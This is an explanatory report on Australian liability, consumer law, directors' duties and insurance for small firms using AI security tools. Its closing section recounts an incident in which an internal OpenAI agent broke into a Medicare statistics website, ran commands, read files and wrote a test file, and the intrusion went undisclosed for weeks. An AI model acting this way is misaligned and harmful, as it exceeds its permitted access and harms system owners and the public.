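Official guidance usually reaches the court through expert witnesses. ASIC had suggested that the public's expectations could help set the standard for RI Advice. Justice Rofe disagreed, holding that in a technical field like cyber risk the standard is that of a reasonable person qualified in the field. Experts will probably have to explain that standard to the court. If an expert were asked what a nine-person firm should have done about AI in 2026, they would very likely start with the small-business guide from ASD's ACSC. The judge could still decide that some of the guide's advice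 was unnecessary for that firm, or that the firm needed to do more.

Guidance can also show that a risk was foreseeable. ASD has warned small firms about false and manipulated AI outputs since January 2026, so a firm can no longer convincingly claim that false output from an AI security tool was unforeseeable.

ASD's May 2026 guidance on AI in cyber defence is for organisations with a chief information security officer, so it is weaker evidence against a ten-person firm than the small-business guide. A small firm could similarly argue that the measures listed in FIIG's case were meant for a larger company. They included passwords of at least 14 characters for privileged accounts and critical updates within 30 days. Allens' *Lessons learned from ASIC's enforcement action against FIIG* (2026) describes these details as a sign that ASIC is becoming more prescriptive. But ASIC and FIIG agreed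 on the list for a company looking after about $3 billion of clients' assets, and the judge didn't have to decide whether each measure was essential.

A firm may have a good reason to depart from the guidance. The joint guidance on agents recommends using them only for low-risk tasks, but the bookkeeping practice might let one lock accounts overnight because a lock is easy to reverse and a thief can do a lot of damage by morning. The owner should write down that reasoning at the time, since even a two-sentence note would be better evidence than an explanation prepared for a court case.

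### What a director owes the company

If the firm is a company, its directors also owe duties to the company. Section 180 of the *Corporations Act 2001* requires a director to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same role at a company in the same circumstances. This duty applies in companies of any size, but not to sole traders or ordinary partnerships.

Even if a company's only director is also its only shareholder, ASIC could take action over a breach of this duty, and so could a liquidator if the attack sent the company broke. In *Cassimatis v ASIC* (2020), two directors of Storm Financial, a financial advice company, argued that they couldn't have breached this duty because they were the company's only shareholders and it was solvent at the time. The courts rejected that argument and found that the directors had exposed the company to a foreseeable risk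 of breaking the law and suffering serious harm.

ASIC brought all three of its cyber cases against the companies, not their directors. A breach by the company doesn't prove that a director was careless, but a director who ignored repeated warnings about an unprotected mailbox would be at some risk.

#### The presumption about advice

Section 189 of the Corporations Act gives directors some protection when they rely on other people. If it applies, a court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise. The information or advice must come from one of these sources:

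- an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent on the subject
- a professional adviser or expert, on a matter the director reasonably believes to be within "the person's professional or expert competence"
- another director or officer, or a committee of directors, acting within their authority.

The director must also rely on the advice in good faith and after making an independent assessment of it.

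An AI security tool doesn't fit this wording well. It isn't an employee or an officer, and the reference to "the person's" competence suggests that Parliament had people and firms in mind. A director could argue that the AI supplier, which is a legal person, prepared the advice. That argument is weak if the supplier states in its terms, as many do, that it doesn't give professional advice, or if nobody at the supplier looked at the firm's systems.

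Losing the presumption doesn't necessarily mean the director did anything wrong. The court then decides from the evidence whether relying on the AI was reasonable. The director can often regain the presumption by asking the IT provider to read the AI's finding and give its own advice. For example, the provider might write, "I've checked the login records and agree that this looks like travel", which is advice from an expert. Merely forwarding the AI's summary would help the director very little.

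The requirement to assess advice independently also applies when the adviser is human. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Centro shopping centre group approved accounts that wrongly classified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and the auditors, but the Federal Court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. Directors can be expected to understand debt better than firewall rules, so for a small-business owner, independently assessing a security alert might just mean comparing it with what they already know, such as whether the payroll officer is overseas.

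The business judgment rule also protects directors who make an honest and rational decision, have no personal interest in the matter, and have informed themselves as far as they reasonably believe is appropriate. It could help an owner who considered an alert and decided to leave the account open until the payroll run finished, but not one who never read the alert and so made no decision.

### Lawyers who relied on invented cases

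Australian courts have dealt with a good deal of unchecked AI output, mostly from lawyers. In *Valu v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs (No 2)* (2025), a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare submissions that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer had not checked the AI's summary, and explained that it "read well". The judge referred the lawyer to the New South Wales legal regulator.

In *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2025), a lawyer used Claude to find cases and a second AI, Microsoft Copilot, to validate the submissions, but four of the citations were still false. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay more than $8,000 in costs personally and referred the matter to the regulator.

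In *Dayal* (2024), the false citations came from an AI feature in legal software rather than a general chatbot. The lawyer still needed to check them, even though the software was a paid professional product. This lawyer is almost certainly the one in ASD's small-business guide, who later lost the right to run a law practice.

These decisions don't set a standard for small-business owners, who don't have a lawyer's duties to the court or as easy a way to check AI advice. The consequences were mostly professional discipline and costs orders, and no customer had to prove negligence.

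Some of the reasoning still applies. A fluent answer is no evidence that anyone checked it, and a second AI isn't an independent check if it sees only the first one's answer. The bookkeeping practice's owner would gain little by pasting an alert into a chatbot that can't see the login records. The comparison with the lawyers is also much closer when the owner could have checked easily. The owner can check an AI's claim that the payroll officer approved a login by asking the officer, just as the lawyers could have looked for the cases.

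### Should cheap AI raise the standard?

One view is that small firms should have to do more now that AI has made good protection affordable. The negligence test partly supports this, because a precaution is less of a burden when it costs less. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather reports and lost their barges in a storm. The court held their owners responsible even though most tug owners at the time didn't supply radios. An Australian court doesn't have to follow that case, but it could reason similarly about a business that refused to spend $10 a month on a tool that would have caught the thief.

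The burden is more than the subscription, however, because somebody has to read the alerts, deal with false alarms and correct the tool's mistakes. The benefit is also less certain than a radio's, since there is little good evidence of how often these tools are wrong in small firms. Multi-factor authentication and tested backups are also cheap and much better proven, so for now a court would have firmer grounds for criticising a firm that lacked them than one that lacked AI.

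The opposite view is that a small firm that bought a tool because it didn't understand security can't fairly be blamed for failing to check it. If the owner could tell whether the AI had read a log correctly, the firm might not need the AI. This argument has considerable merit, and it should protect an owner who followed a plausible recommendation on a technical point, particularly if the IT provider had chosen the tool.

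Following AI advice is a weaker excuse on matters the owner understands. An owner needs no technical skill to know whether an employee is on holiday, or to ask the IT provider before approving a firewall change. The owner also decides how much power to give the tool. If a firm lets an AI agent rewrite firewall rules when nobody there could recognise or reverse a mistake, the careless decision may be to turn that feature on, even if the mistake comes months later.

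Using AI could also leave a careful firm with more evidence against it than a careless one, because the tool keeps a record of every alert the firm dismissed, while a firm without one may have no sign that anything happened. This isn't a good reason to avoid the tool. The courts ask what a reasonable business would have done, so having no means of noticing an attack can itself be a failure. In the Clinical Labs case, firewall records kept for only an hour were among the weaknesses that counted against the company.

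## Can a firm recover its loss from the AI supplier, its IT provider or its insurer?

A firm that loses money because of bad AI security advice can sometimes recover part of the loss, but is unlikely to recover all of it. AI suppliers commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, and it is uncertain whether those caps are enforceable under Australian law. An IT provider is often easier to claim against. An insurer may pay sooner than either, if the policy covers the type of fraud involved.

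Suppose a 12-person architecture practice pays $40 per user per month for an AI security tool that its IT provider chose and manages. The tool flags a new rule that forwards the accounts mailbox to an outside address, but labels it harmless. The IT provider closes the alert without opening the rule. Three weeks later, a thief who has been reading the forwarded emails sends the practice new bank details for a builder, and the practice pays $180,000 into the thief's account without ringing the builder to check.

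The practice should ring its bank first, because the bank may be able to stop or recall some of the money. The practice then has to recover the rest from someone else or bear the loss itself.

### What the AI companies' contracts promise

Many security products run on models from a few large developers, and those developers' business terms are a fair guide to what a small firm can expect. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. Customers also accept that factual claims in outputs may be false and need to be checked independently.

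OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement similarly made customers solely responsible for checking the accuracy of outputs. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts. Its summary of the current terms, *OpenAI Business Terms*, still lists compulsory arbitration (a private hearing instead of a court case) and a liability cap of 12 months' payments. The table also covers Google Workspace, an email and office service.

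| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No warranty | No warranty, though the service must broadly match its documentation | No promises about content |
| Most the company will pay | 12 months' fees, even if it was negligent | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees |
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with some exceptions | Excluded |
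| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco under California law | Arbitration by phone, by video, on paper or in San Francisco, under California law | California courts and law |

The architecture practice pays its AI supplier $5,760 a year (12 users at $40 a month). If the supplier uses similar terms, that is the most the practice can recover under the contract. It might recover nothing, because the supplier could argue that money stolen three weeks after the error is an indirect loss.

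Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* slightly improve the position of Australian customers whose agreements incorporate them. A liability cap based on fees can't be lower than $1,000, which would raise the cap by $40 for a two-person firm paying $960 a year. More usefully, customers can sue in their local courts if the law prevents a California court from resolving the dispute.

An AI supplier that builds on another company's model can be liable to both its customers and that company. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models has to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim related to that product. If the practice sued OpenAI over a security tool, the tool's supplier could therefore have to pay, and it may be a small company with little money.

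### When a business is a "consumer"

The Australian Consumer Law treats many businesses as consumers, which can give a firm rights that its contract doesn't mention. A business is a consumer if it pays $100,000 or less for the goods or services, or if they are of a kind that people ordinarily buy for personal, domestic or household use. The threshold was $40,000 until July 2021. A business that buys goods to resell isn't a consumer of those goods.

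The practice's $5,760 is far below the threshold, and most small firms also pay their IT provider much less than $100,000 a year. But the length of the contract may matter. A 60-person firm that signs up for three years at $50 per user per month commits to paying $108,000, and could lose protection it would have had under one-year contracts.

Whether a firm counts as a consumer under Australian law depends on the price and the kind of product, so Anthropic's description of its commercial services as "not for consumer use" doesn't settle the question.

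A business that supplies services to a consumer guarantees that it will use due care and skill. One wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness, since even a carefully built tool will misread some alerts. The practice would need evidence of how the supplier built, tested or ran the tool, such as records showing that other customers had reported the same mistake months earlier and the supplier hadn't fixed it.

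If the customer has made its purpose known, the supplier also guarantees that the service will be reasonably fit for that purpose. The customer doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless. The practice would argue that it bought the tool to find out which alerts were dangerous, and that a rule that secretly forwards email from an accounts mailbox is a classic sign of email fraud.

The supplier could reply that a tool can be fit for its purpose and still miss some attacks. It could also point to its warnings about checking outputs, because the guarantee doesn't apply if it was unreasonable for the firm to rely on the supplier's skill or judgement. A general warning shouldn't defeat the guarantee if the supplier advertised the tool to owners who can't read a security log. But a court might give the warning more weight here, because the firm only had to open one mail rule to check the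 output.

The remedies for a breach depend on how serious it is. Microsoft tells its Australian customers that the supplier can choose the remedy for a minor failure, such as supplying the service again, but the customer can cancel and seek a refund after a major one. A refund of a few hundred dollars is no use to the practice, which needs compensation for its losses. The law also allows compensation for reasonably foreseeable losses, and a diverted payment is an obvious risk when a thief can read the accounts mailbox.

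### Is the AI a good or a service?

The Australian Consumer Law counts computer software as goods. In *ACCC v Valve* (2016), the Federal Court held that Valve supplied goods when Australians downloaded its video games. Antivirus software that a firm installs on its laptops probably counts as goods for the same reason. An AI that runs on the supplier's computers and only sends back a summary is more likely to be a service, since the customer never receives the software.

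Whether the tool is a good or a service matters because goods must be of acceptable quality even if the supplier took care, and the customer can claim compensation from the manufacturer as well as the seller. If the practice's tool is a good that the IT provider resold, the practice could have a claim against the company that made it. If it is a service, the guarantees generally bind only the business that supplied it.

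Many security products combine goods and services. A program on each laptop might collect records for an AI in a data centre to interpret. The practice's problem was the interpretation, so it should rely mainly on the service guarantees and argue the goods guarantees as an alternative.

### How far can a supplier limit the guarantees?

A contract term that tries to exclude or restrict the consumer guarantees is void, except for products that people don't ordinarily buy for personal or household use. For services of this kind, a supplier may limit its liability to supplying the service again or paying to have it supplied again. An email security subscription for businesses probably falls within the exception, but a general chatbot probably doesn't, because many people use one at home.

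Google Cloud relies on this exception in its Australian terms. Telstra's *Our Customer Terms* (2025) do the same for the Microsoft cloud services it resells, including generative AI.

The exception doesn't allow a cap of 12 months' fees, so a supplier that copied one from its American contract may not have limited the guarantees at all. It might then owe the practice its full share of the loss, whereas a supplier that drafted its terms for Australia might owe only one more month of service, worth $480. No Australian court appears to have ruled on this for an AI service, and suppliers would point out that their caps apply only as far as the law permits.

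A customer can defeat even a well-drafted resupply term by showing that it isn't fair or reasonable for the supplier to rely on it. The court considers the two sides' bargaining strength, whether the customer could have bought a similar service without the term, and whether the customer knew or should have known about it. A 12-person practice that clicked "I agree" has a good argument about bargaining strength but a weaker one about knowledge, because it could have read the term.

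Choosing foreign law doesn't necessarily avoid the guarantees either. Valve's contract specified Washington State law, but the Federal Court still applied the Australian guarantees. Arbitration clauses are a bigger obstacle, because an Australian court generally has to halt a case covered by a valid international arbitration agreement.

### Unfair terms in standard contracts

With only 12 staff, the practice can also challenge unfair terms in a standard form contract, which is a contract the supplier offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A term is unfair if:

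- it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations
- it isn't reasonably necessary to protect the legitimate interests of the party it benefits
- it would cause detriment if that party relied on it.

The supplier has to prove that the term is reasonably necessary. An unfair term is void, and since November 2023 a company that uses one has also faced a maximum penalty of at least $50 million.

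The supplier's best defence of its cap is the price, because no company could insure every customer's bank account for $40 a month. Some cap is therefore reasonable, but it is harder to justify one this low that covers the supplier's own negligence and can't be raised for an extra fee. The caps at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google limit both sides' liability, but they favour the supplier because a small customer is much less likely to cause it a large loss than the other way round. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence makes its cap easier to defend than Anthropic's.

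A resupply term may also be safer for the supplier than a fee cap under the unfair terms rules. Those rules don't apply to terms that legislation expressly permits, and the supplier could argue that the exception for business services expressly permits a resupply term.

In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), a case about a cruise ship, the High Court held that the rules on unfair contract terms can protect someone who made a contract overseas under foreign law, as long as the company carries on business in Australia. It found that a clause stopping passengers from joining a class action was unfair. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar clauses, but the passenger was an individual, and a court might expect a business to look after itself a little better.

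### Misleading claims about a security product

The ban on misleading conduct applies whatever the price of the product, even if the two sides have no contract. If the tool's maker advertised that it "stops all email fraud", the practice could sue the maker even if it bought the tool through its IT provider. The practice would have to show that the claim was misleading, that it relied on the claim, and that this led to the loss. That would be difficult if the owner never saw the advertisement, though the practice might still succeed if the IT provider passed the claim on.

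Statements about the future, such as "you won't need an IT team", count as misleading unless the supplier had reasonable grounds for them. A slogan like "sleep easier" is probably too vague to sue over. The practice should save copies of the product page and sales emails, because the supplier may change its website.

The AI's answer might also be misleading conduct by its supplier. In *ACCC v Trivago* (2020), the Federal Court found that a hotel comparison company had misled people partly through rankings its algorithm produced. By similar reasoning, a supplier could be misleading a firm if its AI's summary calls a mail rule set up by a thief harmless. A court would read the summary together with any warning beside it, so "low risk, not verified" would be much easier to defend than "safe".

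Suppliers sometimes try to block these claims with a clause stating that the customer relied on nothing outside the contract. Google has one in its Workspace terms. Such a clause can't remove the statutory right to sue, although it may be some evidence that the customer didn't rely on the advertising. Google Cloud accepts in its Australian terms that the contract doesn't exclude liability for earlier misrepresentations. The law is less settled on whether a supplier can cap its damages for misleading conduct.

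### Treasury's review

The federal government has examined whether the Australian Consumer Law is adequate for AI. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, Treasury published a discussion paper in October 2024 and took submissions until 12 November. Treasury's final report, *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, came out in October 2025. The main one of its six findings was that existing protections are generally well suited to AI products, especially in combination with other laws.

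Treasury also found several places where the law could be clearer. Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* explains that Treasury saw no need for a wholesale rewrite or a separate chapter on AI. The rules on misleading conduct, consumer guarantees and product safety already cover AI systems, though applying them can be complex. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Treasury recognised that some AI systems have features, such as autonomy and opacity, that may increase the risks to consumers.

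The Australian Consumer Law is broad enough to cover the practice's complaint, but that right has limited value to a firm that can't afford to find out whether a supplier's liability cap is valid. A regulator's test case on AI suppliers' standard terms would probably help small firms more than a new definition.

The review hasn't changed the law. In a statement of 3 October 2025, the government promised to keep reviewing the Australian Consumer Law as AI agents develop, and mentioned broader plans to ban unfair trading practices and strengthen the consumer guarantees (Australian Treasury, 2025). The only next step given on the Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* page is for federal, state and territory governments to consider the findings. Consumer affairs ministers have agreed that it is important to keep monitoring the law.

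### The IT provider

The architecture practice has a better claim against its IT provider than against the AI supplier. Australian law probably governs the contract, the consumer guarantees apply to the provider's services, and the provider's staff closed the alert without looking at the rule. Due care is much easier to judge when a technician skipped a one-minute check than when a model gave a wrong answer.

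Whether the practice can recover its loss from the IT provider depends largely on what the provider agreed to do. If the practice pays it to monitor alerts, the provider looks careless for closing this one unread. If the provider only resold the tool and fixes laptops on request, it may never have taken on the job of reading alerts. A promise in a quote or email that "we'll keep an eye on it" could decide the case.

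Resellers often try to redirect complaints to the product's maker. Telstra tells customers that Microsoft provides the cloud services under a separate agreement. Telstra accepts no liability for matters under that agreement except to the extent that its own negligence caused the loss. These terms are subject to the Australian Consumer Law. A small provider may have copied similar wording, but it wouldn't help the provider much in the practice's case, because the complaint is about the provider's own work.

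Using a provider can also add to the firm's responsibilities. Under Google's Workspace terms, a customer that gives a reseller access to its accounts is solely responsible to Google for that access, and has to set out its rights against the reseller in a separate contract. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design and use of any AI agent they create with its AI services. A firm whose IT provider builds it a custom security agent should therefore get the provider to accept responsibility for the agent in writing.

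### Negligence claims without a contract

The practice would rely on negligence mainly to sue a company it has no contract with, such as the developer of the model inside the tool. The developer's liability cap wouldn't bind the practice, which never agreed to it. But the practice would face the same obstacle as Inoteq, the customer that paid a hacker in the Mobius case, because its loss is purely financial and it could have protected itself by ringing the builder. In *Woolcock Street Investments v CDG* (2004), the High Court rejected a claim by the buyer of a defective commercial building because the buyer hadn't shown that it was unable to protect itself through its purchase contract.

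Courts are somewhat more willing to find a duty when someone gives information on a serious matter and should know that the other person will rely on it. In *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981), a council had to compensate a buyer because its written answer to the buyer's solicitor failed to mention a road-widening plan. The AI supplier knows that customers act on its alerts, so it might owe a similar duty. The developer of the underlying model is more remote. It may not know that the practice exists, and it has warned the AI supplier not to rely on outputs without checking them.

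The Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) gives customers some encouragement. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after its chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Australian courts don't have to follow the decision, and an airline knows its own fares far better than an AI supplier knows who set up a mail rule at an architecture practice.

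### Proving what the AI said, and why

To prove what the tool reported, the practice needs the original alert, the summary, and the record showing that the IT provider closed the alert. Asking the tool again is not enough, because the supplier may have changed the model since then.

Cancelling the subscription could destroy that evidence. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI agreed to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ended, with some exceptions. Telstra gives customers of its Microsoft services at most 90 days after a subscription ends to extract their data, but a customer that asks Telstra to disable its account instead can't extract any. The practice should export its records before telling the supplier it is leaving.

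It is much harder to prove why the tool was wrong. The cause might be a hallucination, a hidden instruction from the thief, a setting that the IT provider chose, or a log that never reached the AI. Who is at fault depends on the cause. For example, if the IT provider had switched off the feature that reads mail rules, the AI supplier may have done nothing wrong. A chatbot's later explanation of its mistake isn't reliable evidence, because the model generates it afresh and may get the cause wrong.

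The supplier holds most of the other evidence, such as its test results, the model version and complaints from other customers. A court can order a party to hand over relevant documents, but this is slow and expensive when the party is overseas, and an arbitrator may order less disclosure. An expert could easily charge more to examine the system than the practice pays for the tool in a year. These difficulties are another reason to prefer the fitness guarantee to a claim of carelessness, since the practice could rely on what the tool did without having to explain how the model works.

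The practice also has to show that a correct alert would have saved the money. It has a strong case if the IT provider normally disables suspicious rules within an hour, since the thief needed three weeks. If the provider had ignored the last five genuine warnings, the supplier would argue that a sixth would have made no difference.

### What insurance might pay

Cyber insurance usually covers a firm's own costs after an attack, such as investigators and lost income, and some claims by other people. Professional indemnity insurance covers claims by clients over the firm's professional work. The practice lost its own money, so it would turn first to its cyber policy. If the thief had tricked one of its clients into paying a false invoice, the client might have sued the practice, and the professional indemnity policy could have mattered more. Some professional indemnity policies exclude cyber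 attacks, which can leave a firm with losses that neither policy covers.

#### Fraud limits

Insurers often treat tricking someone into making a payment differently from hacking, even when the thief did both. A policy with a $1 million limit might pay only $100,000 for this kind of fraud, or cover it only as an optional extra. Some policies also require the firm to confirm new bank details by phone. The practice didn't do this, so its insurer might refuse the claim.

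A policy's wording can matter more than its limit. In *Inchcape v Chubb* (2022), a motor company claimed on a computer crime policy after a ransomware attack. The Federal Court held that cover for "direct financial loss" didn't include much of what the company had spent on its response. An owner should ask the broker to confirm in writing what the policy would pay for a realistic loss, such as a diverted payment.

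#### Security conditions

Insurance application forms commonly ask about multi-factor authentication, backups and software updates. If a firm innocently gives a wrong answer that it should have got right, the insurer can generally reduce the payout to reflect what it would have done had it known the truth. If the answer is fraudulent, the firm can lose the whole policy. An owner who has a chatbot complete the form is still responsible for the answers, and the chatbot might invent a plausible one, such as that multi-factor authentication is on for all accounts.

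The *Insurance Contracts Act 1984* gives firms some protection if they break a security condition after the policy starts. Broadly, an insurer can't refuse a claim because of a lapse that didn't contribute to the loss, though it can reduce the payment if the lapse harmed its interests in some other way. If the practice had stopped backing up its data, for example, the insurer couldn't reject this claim for that reason, because the missing backups had nothing to do with the diverted payment. It could reject the claim if the practice had turned off multi-factor authentication on the accounts mailbox and the thief got in that way.

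#### AI exclusions

Australian insurers each use their own wording, so in 2026 an owner has to read the policy to find out how it treats AI. A policy that doesn't mention AI should generally cover a theft on its usual terms, whether a person or a tool missed the warning. An exclusion for losses "arising out of" the use of AI could be very broad, because the practice's loss arguably arose from both the thief's fraud and the tool's mistake.

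Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in US general liability insurance in January 2026. They don't apply to an Australian policy unless the insurer adopts similar wording, but a firm should check for new exclusions at each renewal. It is also worth asking the broker whether the firm is covered if its AI security tool wrongly classifies an attack as harmless.

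An insurer that pays a firm's claim can usually take action in the firm's name against whoever caused the loss. The AI supplier's liability cap reduces what the insurer can recover, and some policies restrict cover when the firm has agreed to limit its rights against others. Under the Act, an insurer can't rely on such a restriction unless it clearly told the firm about it in writing before the policy began. The practice should still tell its broker about the cap.

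### How the $180,000 might be divided

In most Australian claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, each wrongdoer pays only for its share of the responsibility, a rule called proportionate liability. The practice can't make the IT provider cover the AI supplier's share, so it bears any part of that share above the supplier's liability cap, even if the provider is well insured.

As an illustration only, a court might hold the practice 50% responsible for not ringing the builder, the IT provider 30% responsible for closing the alert without reading it, and the AI supplier 20% responsible for the wrong summary.

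| | Share of the $180,000 | If the cap holds | If the cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT provider (30%) | $54,000 | Pays $54,000 | Pays $54,000 |
| AI supplier (20%) | $36,000 | Pays $5,760 | Pays $36,000 |
| Architecture practice (50%) | $90,000 | Bears $120,240 | Bears $90,000 |

The dispute over the cap is therefore worth $30,240. If the supplier instead has a valid resupply term and owes only another month of service, the practice bears $125,520.

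Holding the thief partly responsible could greatly change these figures. In *Hunt & Hunt v Mitchell Morgan* (2013), a lender lost money to fraudsters after its solicitors drafted a mortgage badly. The High Court treated the fraudsters as wrongdoers too, and the solicitors had to pay only 12.5% of the loss. Suppose a New South Wales court first deducted the practice's 50% share, then held the thief responsible for 70% of the remaining $90,000. The provider and the supplier would owe $27,000 in total, or $16,200 and $10,800 respectively if split in the same ratio as before. The dispute over the cap would then affect only $5,040.

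That outcome isn't certain. A court might give the thief a smaller share because the provider's job was to guard against this kind of fraud. It is less clear how the rule works when nobody can identify the thief. In Victoria, a court generally can't allocate a share to someone who isn't a party to the case, so an unknown thief wouldn't reduce what the others owe. The rules also vary with the type of claim. For example, a federal provision reduces damages for misleading conduct when the claimant was careless, but it doesn't mention the consumer guarantees.

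Insurance could matter more than claims against the other two companies. A cyber policy with a $100,000 fraud limit would leave the practice $80,000 short, ignoring any excess, before the practice recovered anything from them. The policy and the *Insurance Contracts Act* would then determine how the practice and its insurer shared any money they recovered.

If the insurer refuses to pay, the practice should concentrate on the IT provider. The Local Court in New South Wales can hear claims of up to $100,000, so the practice could bring a $54,000 claim there. Arbitrating against the AI supplier in San Francisco over $30,240 could easily cost more than the practice would win. The practice could seek a settlement more cheaply by having a lawyer write to the supplier, pointing out that its liability cap may be void and that penalties apply to unfair terms.

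The practice could have reduced the gap by negotiating with its IT provider before the incident. For instance, it could have asked the provider to open every alert about a mail rule, accept liability of up to $250,000 for failing to do so, and prove it was insured for that amount. A local provider might agree to that for a modest extra fee, but a global AI supplier is unlikely to change its contract for a customer paying $5,760 a year.

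## What does Australia require of the companies that make the AI?

AI developers have to follow the same privacy, consumer and criminal laws as other businesses. As of early December 2026, no Australian Act specifically requires them to check that an AI model is secure before selling it, or to tell anyone if the model breaks into someone's computers. A small customer has little hope of changing a global AI company's contract, but Parliament could impose duties that no contract can remove. The government announced tougher rules on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare website, but it hasn't published a bill.

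### The ten guardrails and what replaced them

In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Organisations that developed or used such AI would have had to set up accountability and risk management processes, protect their systems and data, test and monitor their models, and make sure people could intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved, let those affected challenge the outcome, share information with other companies in the supply chain, keep records, and show that they complied. The government proposed applying the same rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, whatever their eventual use.

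The supply chain guardrail would probably have helped small firms most. It would have required a model's developer to tell AI suppliers about the model's risks, so suppliers would have had better information to give their customers.

The Australian Government (2024) took submissions for four weeks, until 4 October. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. Its Coalition members disagreed with parts of the report. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wanted AI policy to protect cyber security and national security without hindering the opportunities AI offers, including new jobs.

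In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped the ten mandatory guardrails and the idea of a single AI Act because it thought existing laws could deal with most of the risks. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, promises "targeted" new laws where needed. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had argued for a similar approach. Its inquiry report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, recommends AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because poorly designed regulation could stifle the technology. The Commission estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over a decade, but this figure doesn't show how much of the gain the guardrails would have prevented.

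The government also set up the Australian AI Safety Institute, which can't fine anyone. Ayres and Charlton's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* says the institute's job is to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support action on risks. By July 2026 it had begun safety tests of frontier systems and finished a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting, according to a joint statement by Australian Government ministers.

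The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's final report. Its policy changed again on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would have mandatory AI standards after all, drafted by a new Office of AI in his department. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes the speech as a significant shift.

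This time the government gave up the idea that existing law, with a few additions, would be enough. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Albanese's reasons were public trust in AI and the danger of "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security" to foreign monopolies. But the government didn't bring back the ten guardrails. Its firmest commitments were that AI data centres would have to pay for new power generation and that it wouldn't weaken copyright law. Kuang pointed out in *Australia is changing course on AI* that crucial details were still to come.

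Five days later, ministers released a list of AI safety priorities, including privacy reform, workplace safety, and consumer risks from AI agents that shop for people. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but questioned whether the list was coherent.

### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Around 4 or 5 am on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

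The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public part of the site, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

Nobody in the government noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November.

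| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
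| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed that the flaw was real | 88 |

The news reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. By 24 September, Albanese had told the public about it while at the United Nations in New York.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. OpenAI was reviewing its own agent, but Albanese has also said that no personal details were taken. It is less clear what happened to three other government systems. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, described them as potentially compromised, and the Guardian later reported that the agent had accessed all three.

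OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to Parliament's AI inquiry.

The incident exposed a gap in the reporting laws. The duties that might apply to a small firm after an attack fall mainly on the victim, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had a record of this intrusion while Services Australia didn't know about it.

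### The plan of 10 November 2026

The government had ordered a rapid review of the incident in September. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the findings secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Services Australia helped carry out the review, and because the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell how critically the review looked at the agency's own security.

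On the same day, Albanese announced six duties for "frontier AI companies", the developers of the most advanced models. The table's list comes from *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. The second column is an assessment of what each duty could do for a small firm.

| Proposed duty | What a small firm might get from it |
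|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Less risk that a developer's own agent attacks the firm |
| Identify and manage serious risks from its models | Safer models, though a misread security alert may not count as a serious risk |
| Rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents | An earlier warning, if the government passes it on |
| Allow independent evaluation of its models | Test results from someone other than the seller, if anyone publishes them |
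| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Public promises to compare with what the developer does |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Protection that doesn't go out of date as quickly |

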